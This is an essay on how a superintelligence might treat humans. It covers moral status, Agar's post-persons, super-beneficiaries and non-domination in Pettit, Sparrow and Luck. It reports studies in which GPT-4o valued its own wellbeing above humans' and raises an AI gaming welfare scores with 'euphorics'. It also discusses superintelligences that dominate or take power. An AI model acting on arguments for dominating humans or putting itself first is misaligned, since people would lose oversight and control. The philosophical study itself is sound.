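In 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described a principle that he attributed to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had written about "ultraintelligent" machines in 1965. Good called it the "Meta-Golden Rule", and Vinge paraphrased it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge couldn't find where Good had published it and relied on his memory of hearing about it in the 1960s.

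The rule makes the consistency argument a reason for people to treat animals better. A woman who wants a superintelligence to treat her gently should treat pigs gently. If she refuses, it is fair to criticize her under the rule for asking for mercy that she doesn't give.

The rule is much less effective as an argument addressed to the superintelligence. A machine with no superiors has no one to ask for mercy. If it suspected that it had superiors, following the rule would be the same uncertain bet as behaving well in case a cosmic judge exists. Vinge reported that most of his friends didn't believe in the rule, because it is so hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

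One could instead read the rule as purely moral, so that the machine only has to imagine a superior. But a machine might sincerely accept being used by something much wiser, as some religious people would accept anything God asked of them, and it could then use humans without breaking the rule. The rule also doesn't specify who counts as an inferior, and if wheat counts, farmers break the rule by harvesting it.

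So for humans facing a superintelligence, the rule is mainly a hope. Vinge suggested that if people could follow it themselves, this might indicate how plausible such kindness is in our universe. That resembles Christiano's argument from human kindness, and the evidence is just as mixed, since people have built sanctuaries for retired chimpanzees but also slaughter more than 70 billion farm animals a year.

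### Threshold and scalar accounts

*Moral status* is what makes a being's interests count morally, and it determines how much and in what way they count. Shepherd, in *Preliminaries*, describes it as a kind of placeholder for reasons to treat a being in certain ways. If a dog has moral status, some reasons not to kick it concern the dog itself, not only its owner.

On a *scalar* account, moral status rises continuously with some capacity. On a *threshold* account, a being needs enough of the capacity to have the status, but having more than that doesn't raise it. Voting works this way in most countries, where a citizen of 60 has no more votes than a citizen of 20.

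Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, borrows a further distinction from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Beyond a *strong* threshold, no improvement in the capacity affects status. Beyond a *weak* one, moderate improvements don't affect status, but very large ones might. Agar's example is a language school that sorts its pupils by a test. Pupils in the intermediate Spanish class vary a good deal in ability, and the school treats them all alike, but it still has an advanced class.

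Suppose, unrealistically, that a single number measured how well a being can reason about what to do. The table uses invented scores to show what each account would imply.

| Account | Mouse (score 1) | Less able adult (80) | More able adult (120) | Superintelligence (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 1 | 80 | 120 | 10,000 |
| Strong threshold at 50 | Below a person | Person | Person | Person |
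| Weak thresholds at 50 and 5,000 | Below a person | Person | Person | Above a person |

Under the scalar account, the more able adult has one and a half times the status of the other, which almost nobody accepts. Both threshold accounts give the two adults equal status, but they make a small difference at the boundary matter a great deal. A being that scores 49 has less status than one that scores 51, although the gap between 51 and 120 makes no difference.

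Most people believe that all human adults are morally equal. That belief counts against the scalar account, but it can't help us choose between a strong threshold and a weak one. Those two accounts disagree only about beings far above the narrow range of human intelligence, and nobody has any experience of such beings.

### Whether any being could rank above persons

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that a moral status higher than ours probably isn't possible. He counts someone as a person if they can act on reasons, hold others accountable and answer for their own actions. He thinks that if biotechnology made people much better at this, they would be enhanced persons, not a new kind of being with a higher status. He accepts that his inability to picture a higher status may be a failure of imagination, but he finds the idea unconvincing until somebody can say what threshold a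 being would have to cross to reach it.

A related doubt is that persons already seem to have the strongest possible protection. If nobody may ever sacrifice a person for the benefit of others, no being could have a stronger right. Jeff McMahan, who calls the higher beings "supra-persons", answers that this protection isn't absolute. Most people think it would be wrong to kill one innocent person to save two others, but many accept that it could be right if it saved enough people. If killing a person is justified only when it saves a million people, killing a supra-person might be justified only when it saves a billion. McMahan's answer explains what a higher status would consist of, but not what would give a being that status.

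Agar thinks we should expect to be unable to identify what would give a being higher moral standing than ours. If it is a mental ability, beings that lack it will usually be unable to understand it. He compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which many people can state but only those who could work through the main steps of the proof really understand. Anyone who properly understood a higher being's reasoning could do some of it, and would therefore belong to the higher category, perhaps as a slow member.

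That would explain why we can't describe a higher status, but so would the absence of any such status. Agar thinks a higher status is likely because we already recognise three levels, with rocks having no status, sentient animals such as sheep having some, and persons having more, and because practical reasoning can improve without limit. He adds that we should defer to sincere beings who reason better than we do, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1. He expects such beings to conclude that a higher level exists.

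The progression from rocks to sheep to persons is weaker evidence than it looks for a moral status above persons. Sheep rank above rocks because they can feel, and persons rank above sheep because they can reason. Only the second step is on the scale of reasoning that Agar extends upwards, and one threshold on that scale doesn't make another likely.

If a superintelligence ranked itself above humans, they would also have no good way to tell whether it was sincere. It would have a great deal to gain from the ranking, and on Agar's own account humans couldn't follow its reasons. Students who defer to a mathematician about whether 0.999 recurring equals 1 can check at least some of what they are told, and the mathematician rarely gains anything from their believing it. If a superintelligence's goals were separate from its intelligence, it might not care what the right answer was.

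Douglas also thinks that Buchanan's reply fails and that we can't rule out a higher moral status. This is reasonable, since it requires only that nobody has shown such a status to be impossible. But the mere possibility doesn't entitle a keeper to act as though it had that status.

### Why Agar would not create them

Agar concludes that higher beings, which he calls "post-persons", are probably possible and that people should avoid creating them. He assumes they would treat ordinary humans exactly as humans deserved, without abuse, but thinks this could still be very bad for humans.

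He distinguishes emergencies from opportunities. In a great enough emergency, people may sacrifice a few to save many, for instance by sending nuclear workers to their deaths to stop a reactor from destroying a town. An opportunity is a chance to gain a large benefit, such as a medical advance. People think this justifies killing monkeys but not humans.

Agar considers two explanations of why nobody may sacrifice a person for a benefit. The first is that persons can reason, which would still be true if post-persons, beings with higher moral status than persons, appeared. The second is that nothing has higher moral status than a person, which would no longer be true. He favours the second because in every case we know of where one party has higher status, it seems entitled to use the lower one. For example, we feed carrots to rabbits, and we give rhesus monkeys painful diseases to find treatments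 for people. If post-persons descended from humans and had illnesses of their own, ordinary humans might be ideal research subjects.

Agar doubts that humans would get much in return. Monkeys have contributed a great deal to research on Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would treat a monkey while a human patient was waiting. Similarly, post-persons would probably meet all their own needs before they did much for humans. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, people can avoid these conflicts by not creating them. Agar compares this to climate change, where a moderate risk of a very bad outcome is reason enough to cut emissions, even though the technologies that produce them also bring benefits.

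His evidence for the second explanation depends on the first step of the consistency argument. If our use of monkeys is wrong, it can't show that a higher being may use us. His conclusion therefore has most force for people who think animal experiments are justified. They can either hold that reasoning gives humans permanent protection or accept that humans would lose that protection if a higher being existed.

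Douglas suggested to Agar that a small difference in status might matter only in emergencies. Agar replies that the status gaps we know of, such as the one between sheep and people, greatly affect everyday treatment. Douglas has also argued that creating higher beings needn't worsen the overall distribution of protection from harm. Ordinary humans might have less protection, but the new beings would have more than anyone has now. From an impartial point of view, the gain could offset the loss, though this wouldn't give an ordinary human any reason to welcome the change.

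### Larger interests without higher status

A being can have a claim to more resources without having a higher status. A nurse who gives morphine to a patient with a broken leg and aspirin to one with a headache treats them as equals, since the first patient has more at stake.

Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. This creature gains far more well-being from other people's resources than those people lose by giving them up. A utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, and readers could take comfort that no such creature existed.

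Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in 2021 that digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", beings far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might run on very little energy, think thousands of times faster than a brain, or feel pleasures more intense than any human has felt. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish super-beneficiaries from "super-patients", whose interests would count for more because of their higher moral status.

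A small example shows how far equal consideration could go. Suppose 100 humans and one machine share 101,000 units of resources a year. A human who gets *x* units has a well-being of ln *x*, the natural logarithm of *x*, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The machine thinks so fast that it lives through 10,000 subjective years in each calendar year. Each of these is as good for it, with *y* units, as a year would be for a human with the same number. Every subjective year counts equally, whoever lives it, so the total is

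100 ln *x* + 10,000 ln *y*

If each human has *x* units and the machine has *y*, an extra unit adds 1/*x* to the total if a human gets it and 10,000/*y* if the machine does. The total is highest when these two gains are equal, which means the machine gets 10,000 times as much as each human.

| Division | Each human gets | The machine gets | Well-being of each human | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
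| Equal shares | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.9 | About 69,800 |
| Highest total | 10 | 100,000 | 2.3 | About 115,400 |

The machine ends up with 99 percent of the resources, although nobody has given it a higher status. If each extra unit were as valuable as the last, the machine would get everything.

The result depends on both equal consideration and the aim of maximising the total. Someone who thinks fairness requires equal shares can agree that the machine's years count as much as anyone's and still divide the resources equally. A believer in property rights can agree that the machine would get more out of a farm but deny that it may take the farm. If the machine had a higher status, its rights might also be stronger, which would weaken both replies.

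Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a compromise could satisfy both sides almost completely. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99 percent of all resources, total well-being would be nearly as high as if they got everything, and humans might do very well on the remaining 0.01 percent. If machines made the economy a million times larger, that share would be 100 times the size of today's economy.

All of this assumes that a more intelligent being has more to gain. A machine that could outthink everyone might feel nothing, and then it might have no well-being to increase. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* describes attempts to measure "functional wellbeing" in language models. Smaller and faster models generally scored higher than larger ones in the same family, and some images and texts, which the researchers call "euphorics", raised the scores sharply. A high score doesn't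 show that a model feels anything. If resources went to whichever being scored highest, an AI could also strengthen its claim to them by showing itself euphorics.

### How language models rank humans, animals and AIs

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested how current language models make these comparisons. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, answering only "A" or "B". One choice was between saving a child from a terminal illness and saving an OpenAI model from permanent deletion. They usually asked each question ten times, swapped the order of the options, then worked out which set of values best predicted the answers.

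To compare amounts, they fitted a curve to the value of *N* units of each good, such as *N* years of healthy life for a particular person or AI:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Researchers calculated how many units of one good a language model valued as much as one unit of another. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some humans. In a separate comparison, it valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones.

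These ratios sound more precise than they are, because the curve turns small gaps in value into large ratios. If *a* is 0.5 for both goods, a gap of 1.15, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3, becomes a ratio of

e^(1.15 / 0.5) ≈ 10

GPT-4o's values barely changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages or embedded them in software logs. But a critic who reworded the instructions found much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. The researchers reported that the ratios moved much closer to one when the model could reason before answering.

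Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, came closer to testing whether models care about species or about intelligence. They gave seven models dilemmas that psychologists had already used on people, and sampled each answer 50 times. When one boat carried a human and another carried dogs or pigs, the models nearly always saved the human, even over 100 animals, and favoured the human more strongly than adults or children had.

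In another set of dilemmas, a human and a chimpanzee were both dying and there was only enough medicine for one. In an earlier study, 296 people had answered the same questions and favoured the human regardless of their mental abilities. All seven models were neutral when the human and the chimpanzee had equal mental abilities. When the chimpanzee had greater abilities, five models favoured it and two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, were neutral.

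Consistently ranking beings this way would imply something close to the second step of the consistency argument, and would favour a superintelligence over a human. But none of the dilemmas included a being more capable than humans. They also described mental ability so prominently that the models may have used it just because it was mentioned. Jotautaitė and colleagues note that the models might have treated an irrelevant feature the same way, and that the models' training data probably included the original surveys.

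Their other results suggest that the models also repeat human habits. On average, 17 models labelled 86 percent of 1,003 speciesist statements as speciesist but only 34 percent as morally wrong. In a smaller test, four models almost always refused to continue sentences about killing or eating cats, dogs and dolphins, but usually continued similar sentences about pigs, cows and chickens. More capable models were no more likely to condemn speciesism. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer trend for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, where larger models agreed more closely with human preferences. People who answered those dilemmas strongly preferred to spare humans over pets.

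### From answers to conduct

The main weakness of these studies is that the models faced no consequences for their answers. People often say one thing and do another, and *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several studies that found a similar gap in language models. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also shows that forcing a model to pick A or B hides weak preferences and indifference. When the models could decline to choose in concrete scenarios, many did so consistently, and the match between their stated values and their choices fell to about zero or below.

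*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reduces the problem by making models carry out the tasks they choose. The 20 models in the study, from ten companies, had similar preferences among questions and types of work. These choices are better evidence of what a model will do, but we can't tell from a choice between two pieces of office work how a model would treat a weaker being.

Two other tests from 2026 simulated decisions affecting animals. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) had ten leading models act as travel agents and scored whether their bookings avoided harm to animals. Random choices would have scored 65 percent. No model scored higher than that by default, and nine did significantly worse. All ten improved substantially when their instructions described the company they worked for as an ethical brand.

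*HarvestBench* (2026) tested nine models that controlled a vehicle and could avoid animals by accepting some penalty, such as using extra fuel. Across 7,201 decisions, GPT-5.6 Terra hit 0.4 percent of the animals and the much older GPT-4o mini hit 98.8 percent. The models hit wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests they were partly protecting property. When the researchers removed the sentences about moral expectations from the instructions, the models almost always ran the animals over. Adding four points about driving after the moral instructions raised the kill rates of the middle-ranking models by 15 to 35 percentage points.

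AIs are also gaining power over other AIs. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that models now run experiments on other models, often in deliberately hostile scenarios, and that most of what some AI agents read comes from other agents. If models have any welfare, which is unsettled, it could depend heavily on whether they care about one another. A model that experiments on a weaker one is the closest existing example of a machine with a study population, and researchers could observe what it does instead of asking for its opinions.

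Even good conduct in such tests would be limited evidence of how a superintelligence would treat humans it kept. GPT-5.6 Terra spared nearly all the animals when its instructions mentioned morality, but a person had written those instructions, and a superintelligence that had taken power could write its own.

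## Whether kind treatment by a more powerful keeper is enough

A superintelligence that wrote its own instructions might instruct itself to treat humans kindly. Suppose it left humans on Earth, cured their diseases, let them run their own affairs and went a thousand years without forcing anyone to do anything. They could still complain that it could have forced them at any time. Some philosophers think this complaint is serious enough to make even a kind superintelligence a disaster. Others think it matters much less than how well people live.

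### Freedom as non-domination

In a famous 1958 lecture, Isaiah Berlin described "negative liberty", the idea that people are free as far as nobody interferes with what they could otherwise do. This implies that a slave whose master never gives an order is freer than a citizen who has to pay taxes. The philosopher Philip Pettit rejects that result. He draws on the ancient Roman view that a slave is unfree because he has a master, however much the master lets him do. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

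1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect choices that are otherwise open to the other.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts force as interference, along with attaching a penalty to an option, deceiving someone about it, and credibly threatening to do any of these things. A power is arbitrary, whatever its holder's motives, if the holder can use it at will because nothing effective checks it. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, which people in a given society need in order to live well, such as speaking freely, associating with others and moving house.

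An employer might have the power to fire workers for their political opinions but let them say what they like. Pettit thinks these workers have latitude but not liberty, because they speak with the employer's permission. They may also watch their words. *Digital Domination* (2025) points out that a slave will probably adjust his behaviour to suit his master, who then controls him without intervening.

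Interference can also occur without domination. In a 2012 book, Pettit imagines a man who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard, on condition that the friend returns it only at a day's notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over tonight, he is interfering, but on terms the man set and can end.

Governments interfere with everyone they tax or punish, so Pettit needs to explain how citizens can be free. He answers that people must be able to use courts, elections, the press and protest to contest a decision that ignores their interests or opinions, and that their challenges must be able to change the decision. For example, if people who live where the state plans to build a prison share control of the system equally with everyone else, they have good reason to blame bad luck rather than ill will from the authorities.

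Philip Pettit uses the "eyeball test" for relations among citizens. They pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, whatever they feel, so a shy citizen can pass it and a defiant slave fails. People can also be dominated without knowing it, as the residents of a reserve with a hidden border would be.

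Pettit distinguishes an agent that has the power to interfere from the mere chance that one will appear, so a superintelligence that nobody has built dominates no one. Once it existed and knew it had this power, humans would have reason to complain both that it might use the power and that they were subject to it. The first complaint weakens as interference becomes less likely, but the second stays the same however small the risk.

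### Sparrow's argument against friendly AI

Robert Sparrow's argument that a friendly superintelligence would still be our master relies on the second complaint. It has four steps:

1. People are free only if nobody can interfere in their choices at will.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in human choices at will, because humans couldn't stop it.
3. Friendliness would affect what it wanted to do, but not what it was able to do.
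4. Therefore humans would be unfree even under a friendly superintelligence.

A pet that can roam the whole house can do so only because its owner allows it. Sparrow expects that humans would try to please the superintelligence, as dogs and cats please the people who feed them, and that worrying about how it might react would make it harder for them to plan. He notes that it probably wouldn't have eyes, and that looking into its security cameras wouldn't reassure people that they were its equals. He concludes that people have a strong reason to stop research that could lead to superintelligence, though in some circumstances they should perhaps agree to become its pets.

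He considers an AI that asks people what they want and then does it, as a civil service carries out a parliament's decisions. He replies that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". It has to listen to its citizens, and they have to be able to check it if its reasons don't convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. If humanity voted against damming a river and the AI obeyed, as it had obeyed the previous hundred votes, every one of those votes would still have depended on the AI allowing it to take effect.

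Sparrow also considers an AI that would never want to harm humans. He thinks it would still dominate them if it had the power to harm them should its wishes change, although he admits that this case stretches republican ideas about liberty to their limits. Humans would be free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with that limit would be a genuine agent. Making its motives permanent would also make any mistake in them permanent, so an AI devoted to a crude idea of happiness would keep people in Tegmark's "happiness factory" forever.

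Such a design might also wrong the machine by denying it freedom in order to secure people's. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that if AIs had moral status, designing them to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

Sparrow's argument is weakest if the AI's good motives are permanent. The power to interfere "at will" matters because the AI's will could change. If it never could, it is less clear that humans would depend on it. But humans would have to know that the motives were permanent, and they couldn't tell a machine with such motives from one that only pretended to have them. If a superintelligence could revise its own goals, Sparrow's conclusion follows from Pettit's theory.

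### Luck's comparison with God

Sparrow's conclusion matters a great deal for whether to build such a machine. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, compares the decision to boarding a plane. Most people accept a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they could refuse to board without knowing the odds. Likewise, if life under a friendly superintelligence is the best possible outcome and is still bad, people could decide against building one without knowing the odds of something worse.

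To test Sparrow's argument, Luck replaces the superintelligence with God. He uses a minimal idea of God, adapted from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being that may never intervene in the world. Each of Sparrow's points then seems to apply:

- God would interfere only for good reasons, but Sparrow says a benevolent dictator is still a dictator.
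- God could consult people, but they couldn't overthrow God if they disagreed.
- God can't want to do evil, yet believers still regard God as an agent, so an AI that can't want to harm people might be one too.
- Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal.

So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should hope that God doesn't exist, whether or not they believe in God. Luck expects many people to find this hard to accept. He also notes that Pettit wondered in 1997 whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic he described.

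Some people accept the conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God and didn't want the universe to be like that. Luck suggests that everyone else give up the premise that people should want to be completely free. He describes two futures to show why. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity develop powerful technologies, and people become decadent despite its efforts. They grow afraid of losing their luxuries and plan to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or might soon build one. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, so humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack.

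Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though its AI dominates humanity, and concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be under something that could override them but would do so only when that was right. Such an AI wouldn't step in every time it could prevent a wrong. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette but not from scolding the child a little too harshly, because in that case the parent's freedom to raise the child matters more.

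Luck finds support in family life. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because the supervision needed to remove it would destroy the intimacy and care that children need. Parents should still dominate their children as little as they can. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children. He isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us, but he claims that if its existence would be bad, our loss of freedom needn't be the reason.

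The two futures show that it can be right to interfere with people. Pettit already accepts this, since the police in a free republic stop murderers. But the futures don't show that people gain by being in someone's power generally. Humanity could give an AI an irrevocable mandate to prevent genocide while keeping control of everything else. The AI would then dominate humans in one respect, but Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable only when it threatens basic liberties, and exterminating aliens isn't a basic liberty. However, a superintelligence strong enough to enforce this mandate could also exceed it.

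The comparison with God has limits too. God is good by definition, while an AI's goodness would depend on the people who trained it. People can also choose whether to build an AI. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, reply to Luck that the idea of being "rightly dominated" by an AI is highly problematic if we understand how the AI works, and even more so if we don't. Their second point seems right, because people who couldn't understand the AI would have no way to tell whether an override was justified or merely suited the AI.

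Price and Vold describe a similar trade-off between safety and autonomy in *Living with artificial intelligence*. For safety, people want machines whose ethics are better than their own, but such machines might police human values. In Luck's second future, this policing prevents an atrocity. The same machine might also decide, perhaps rightly, that eating meat was an atrocity, and nobody could appeal the decision.

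### Citizens, sovereign peoples and tolerated neighbours

Humans under a superintelligence might still live with it on acceptable terms. States are also far stronger than any of their citizens, so Pettit's account of the state suggests a minimum for those terms. Pettit identifies three state powers that a people must limit: the power to stop them from leaving, to treat similar cases differently, and to make whatever laws the state wishes. A keeper that accepted these limits would let people emigrate, would follow its own published rules, and would change those rules when enough people objected.

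In *Zoopolis*, their 2011 book on the political rights of animals, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that all sentient animals have basic rights, including a right not to be killed or used for human purposes. They think what else humans owe to animals depends on the animals' relationship with human society, just as a country owes different things to its citizens, to other nations and to foreigners who live within its borders.

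The book argues that domesticated animals should be citizens because people took their ancestors from the wild and bred them to depend on human society. A dog would have a right to live in the community, get medical care, and have its interests count in public decisions, and in return it would have to learn not to bite. It would take part in those decisions through people who know it well enough to tell what it wants, an idea the book borrows from work on the citizenship of people with severe cognitive disabilities.

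Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that wild animals should have sovereignty over the places where they live. Humans could visit, or help in a disaster if that didn't undermine the animals' ability to run their own lives, but they couldn't colonise the territory or poison its rivers. Pigeons, squirrels, rats and urban foxes live among people without belonging to anyone. Donaldson and Kymlicka would make them "denizens", with a secure right to stay but fewer benefits and duties than citizens. A city could keep foxes out of its rubbish but couldn't exterminate them.

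| Status | What it would give humans under a superintelligence | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | A home in its society, a share of the benefits and a say in decisions | Control, if machines greatly outnumber them |
| Sovereignty | Their own territory and laws, and protection from pollution and invasion | A say in anything beyond the border |
| Denizenship | A right to stay where they are and mostly be left alone | A share of the benefits, and any say in how the place changes |

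Citizenship would suit humans better than dogs in one way, because humans can say what they want. But if eight trillion AI copies each had a vote, eight billion humans would have 0.1 percent of the votes, so they would need rights that no majority could remove. Citizenship also brings duties. Donaldson and Kymlicka would let humans limit breeding among some domesticated animals, and a crowded society might similarly expect humans to limit how many children they have.

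Sovereignty is the closest of the three to ordinary political independence. Unlike the keeper of a reserve, the superintelligence couldn't move the border on its own or stop people from crossing it. If waste heat from the superintelligence made Earth unlivable, that would count as an invasion. But sovereign humans could also arm themselves, including by building a rival AI. The superintelligence would probably insist on a treaty banning this, and by signing it humans would give up the one thing that might have made the superintelligence keep to the treaty.

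Under denizenship, people might live in towns between the data centres, with no claim to the machines' medicine but a right not to be cleared away. Schmidhuber, who compares humans to ants, expects them to survive in this way, but without that right. Some people might prefer denizenship to citizenship, because a keeper that owed them less would also ask less of them.

Humans today would have a claim to sovereignty under the reasoning in *Zoopolis*, since they lived on Earth and governed themselves before any superintelligence arrived. If a keeper bred them until they couldn't manage alone, it would owe their descendants citizenship, so it couldn't escape its obligations by making people helpless. The philosopher Oscar Horta objected in 2013 that most wild animals die in pain soon after birth, so their communities resemble failed states more than competent ones. A superintelligence could raise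 the same objection to human sovereignty, citing wars and famines. People could answer that most human children survive to adulthood, and that humans have made their societies much less deadly over the past two centuries.

The arrangement might also look worse to the weaker party. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer wrote a series of imagined memoirs by humans aligned with ants in various ways, and asked which of these arrangements the ants could consider a success. He found no completely satisfactory answer.

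### Who would enforce the terms

In *Zoopolis*, humans would have to enforce all three statuses against themselves. A cow can't sue, so her citizenship would last only as long as enough voters and judges cared about it. Humans under a superintelligence could bring a complaint, but perhaps only to the superintelligence.

Agreements between unequal peoples have often failed for this reason. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there, and in 1877 Congress took the land. Although the Supreme Court was independent of the Congress that had broken the treaty, it did not uphold an award of compensation, about $100 million, until 1980, a century later. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the hills back.

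Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a superintelligence that tries to do its job faithfully under a limited mandate that humans can withdraw. The usual remedy for domination is to reform the institution, for instance by replacing officials or narrowing their powers. Legislators can reform a central bank because they can see what has happened to inflation and appoint someone else. But Rost argues that reform cannot fix domination that comes from the gap in ability itself. Humans could keep a legal right to overrule the superintelligence but be unable to exercise it. The mandate would also tend to grow, because voters who saw the superintelligence manage epidemics better than humans could would be tempted to put it in charge of hospitals, then schools.

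The keeper could instead bind itself, as Matolcsi asks his AI to do when it rewrites its own code. If this permanently removed the keeper's ability to interfere with humans, it would meet Pettit's standard. A promise alone would not, because the keeper could break it.

Rost suggests that several superintelligences with different goals might check one another. Suppose there are three, any two can restrain the third, and each has a 10 percent chance of turning against humans. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least two turn is

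3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so the danger falls from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. If all three came from similar training and tended to fail together, the benefit could almost disappear.

Even if the arrangement were safe, it might replace one master with several acting together. Critics of Pettit similarly object that a people strong enough to control its government could also oppress any individual. Pettit replies that the people act as a team with a few ready plans, such as voting out a government, and have no plan for persecuting someone. He compares them to drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. This answer works because millions of citizens can't easily make a new plan together, whereas three superintelligences could perhaps do so in a second.

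In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, humans live long and comfortable lives among enormously powerful AIs called Minds, and they can leave whenever they like. In *Excession*, one ship's Mind reads people's thoughts without permission. The other Minds find this disgusting, so they shun the offender and give it an obscene nickname, but humans have no way to punish it themselves.

### Welfare and status

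On the welfare view, only how well people's lives go matters, so people have no complaint if a keeper gives them lives as good as any they could have had without it. Wozniak's wish to be the family pet makes sense on this view, provided the keeper is reliable. On the status view, people's standing in relation to those with power over them also matters, and people who need a keeper's permission to live well are still its subjects.

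The two views agree on more than this suggests. A keeper with a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning cruel each year has only about a 37 percent chance of staying kind for a thousand years, so anyone who cares about welfare would want to limit its power. Fear and flattery also make life worse, so both count under the welfare view. Making one's own decisions can even count as part of a good life. That would explain what is wrong with Truman Burbank's life in Cochrane's example, since the television company actually arranges it.

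Imagine two towns whose people do the same things, enjoy the same health and have the same thoughts for a thousand years. One town has no keeper, while the other has a hidden keeper that could intervene at any moment but never does and never would. The welfare view implies that people in the two towns are equally well off and that neither group has a complaint, but Pettit and Sparrow think that people in the second town are unfree. The welfare view accepts the premise that *a power can wrong people only if it makes, or risks making, some difference to how their lives go*, and the status view rejects it.

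The usual evidence that kind treatment is not enough is the case of a slave with a kind master. Most people think she is wronged even if he never mistreats her. But real slaves also faced violence, sale and contempt, and it is hard to imagine the case without them. The philosopher Niko Kolodny draws a different lesson from such cases than Pettit does. In Pettit's summary, Kolodny thinks the wrong is that one person ranks below another. On this view, that happens only between individual natural persons who deal with each other, when the stronger one uses or endorses the greater power or the weaker one submits to it.

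On Kolodny's account, the hidden keeper wouldn't subordinate anyone, because it isn't a natural person and has no dealings with the town. Pettit answers that people in servitude complain mainly of being in someone's power, and only secondly of ranking below them. Slavery involves both wrongs, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right. It is therefore weaker support for Sparrow than it seems, since his conclusion depends on the wrong lying in the power itself.

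The status objection also can't plausibly outweigh everything else. Nearly five million children under five die each year. If a trustworthy superintelligence could save them, it would be hard to tell their parents that the children should die so that humanity could stay out of its power. Even Sparrow concedes that people should perhaps sometimes agree to become pets.

But even if humans accept a keeper because the alternative is worse, the keeper still has further duties to them. A patient who needs surgery to survive can reasonably accept the only surgeon available, but the surgeon still has to ask before operating. Suppose a superintelligence could save the children and also give humans a working veto over what it did to them, without making anyone's life worse. On the welfare view, it has no reason to add the veto, since nobody would be better off. Most people would still want the veto,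 and would be suspicious of a keeper that refused it despite having nothing to lose.
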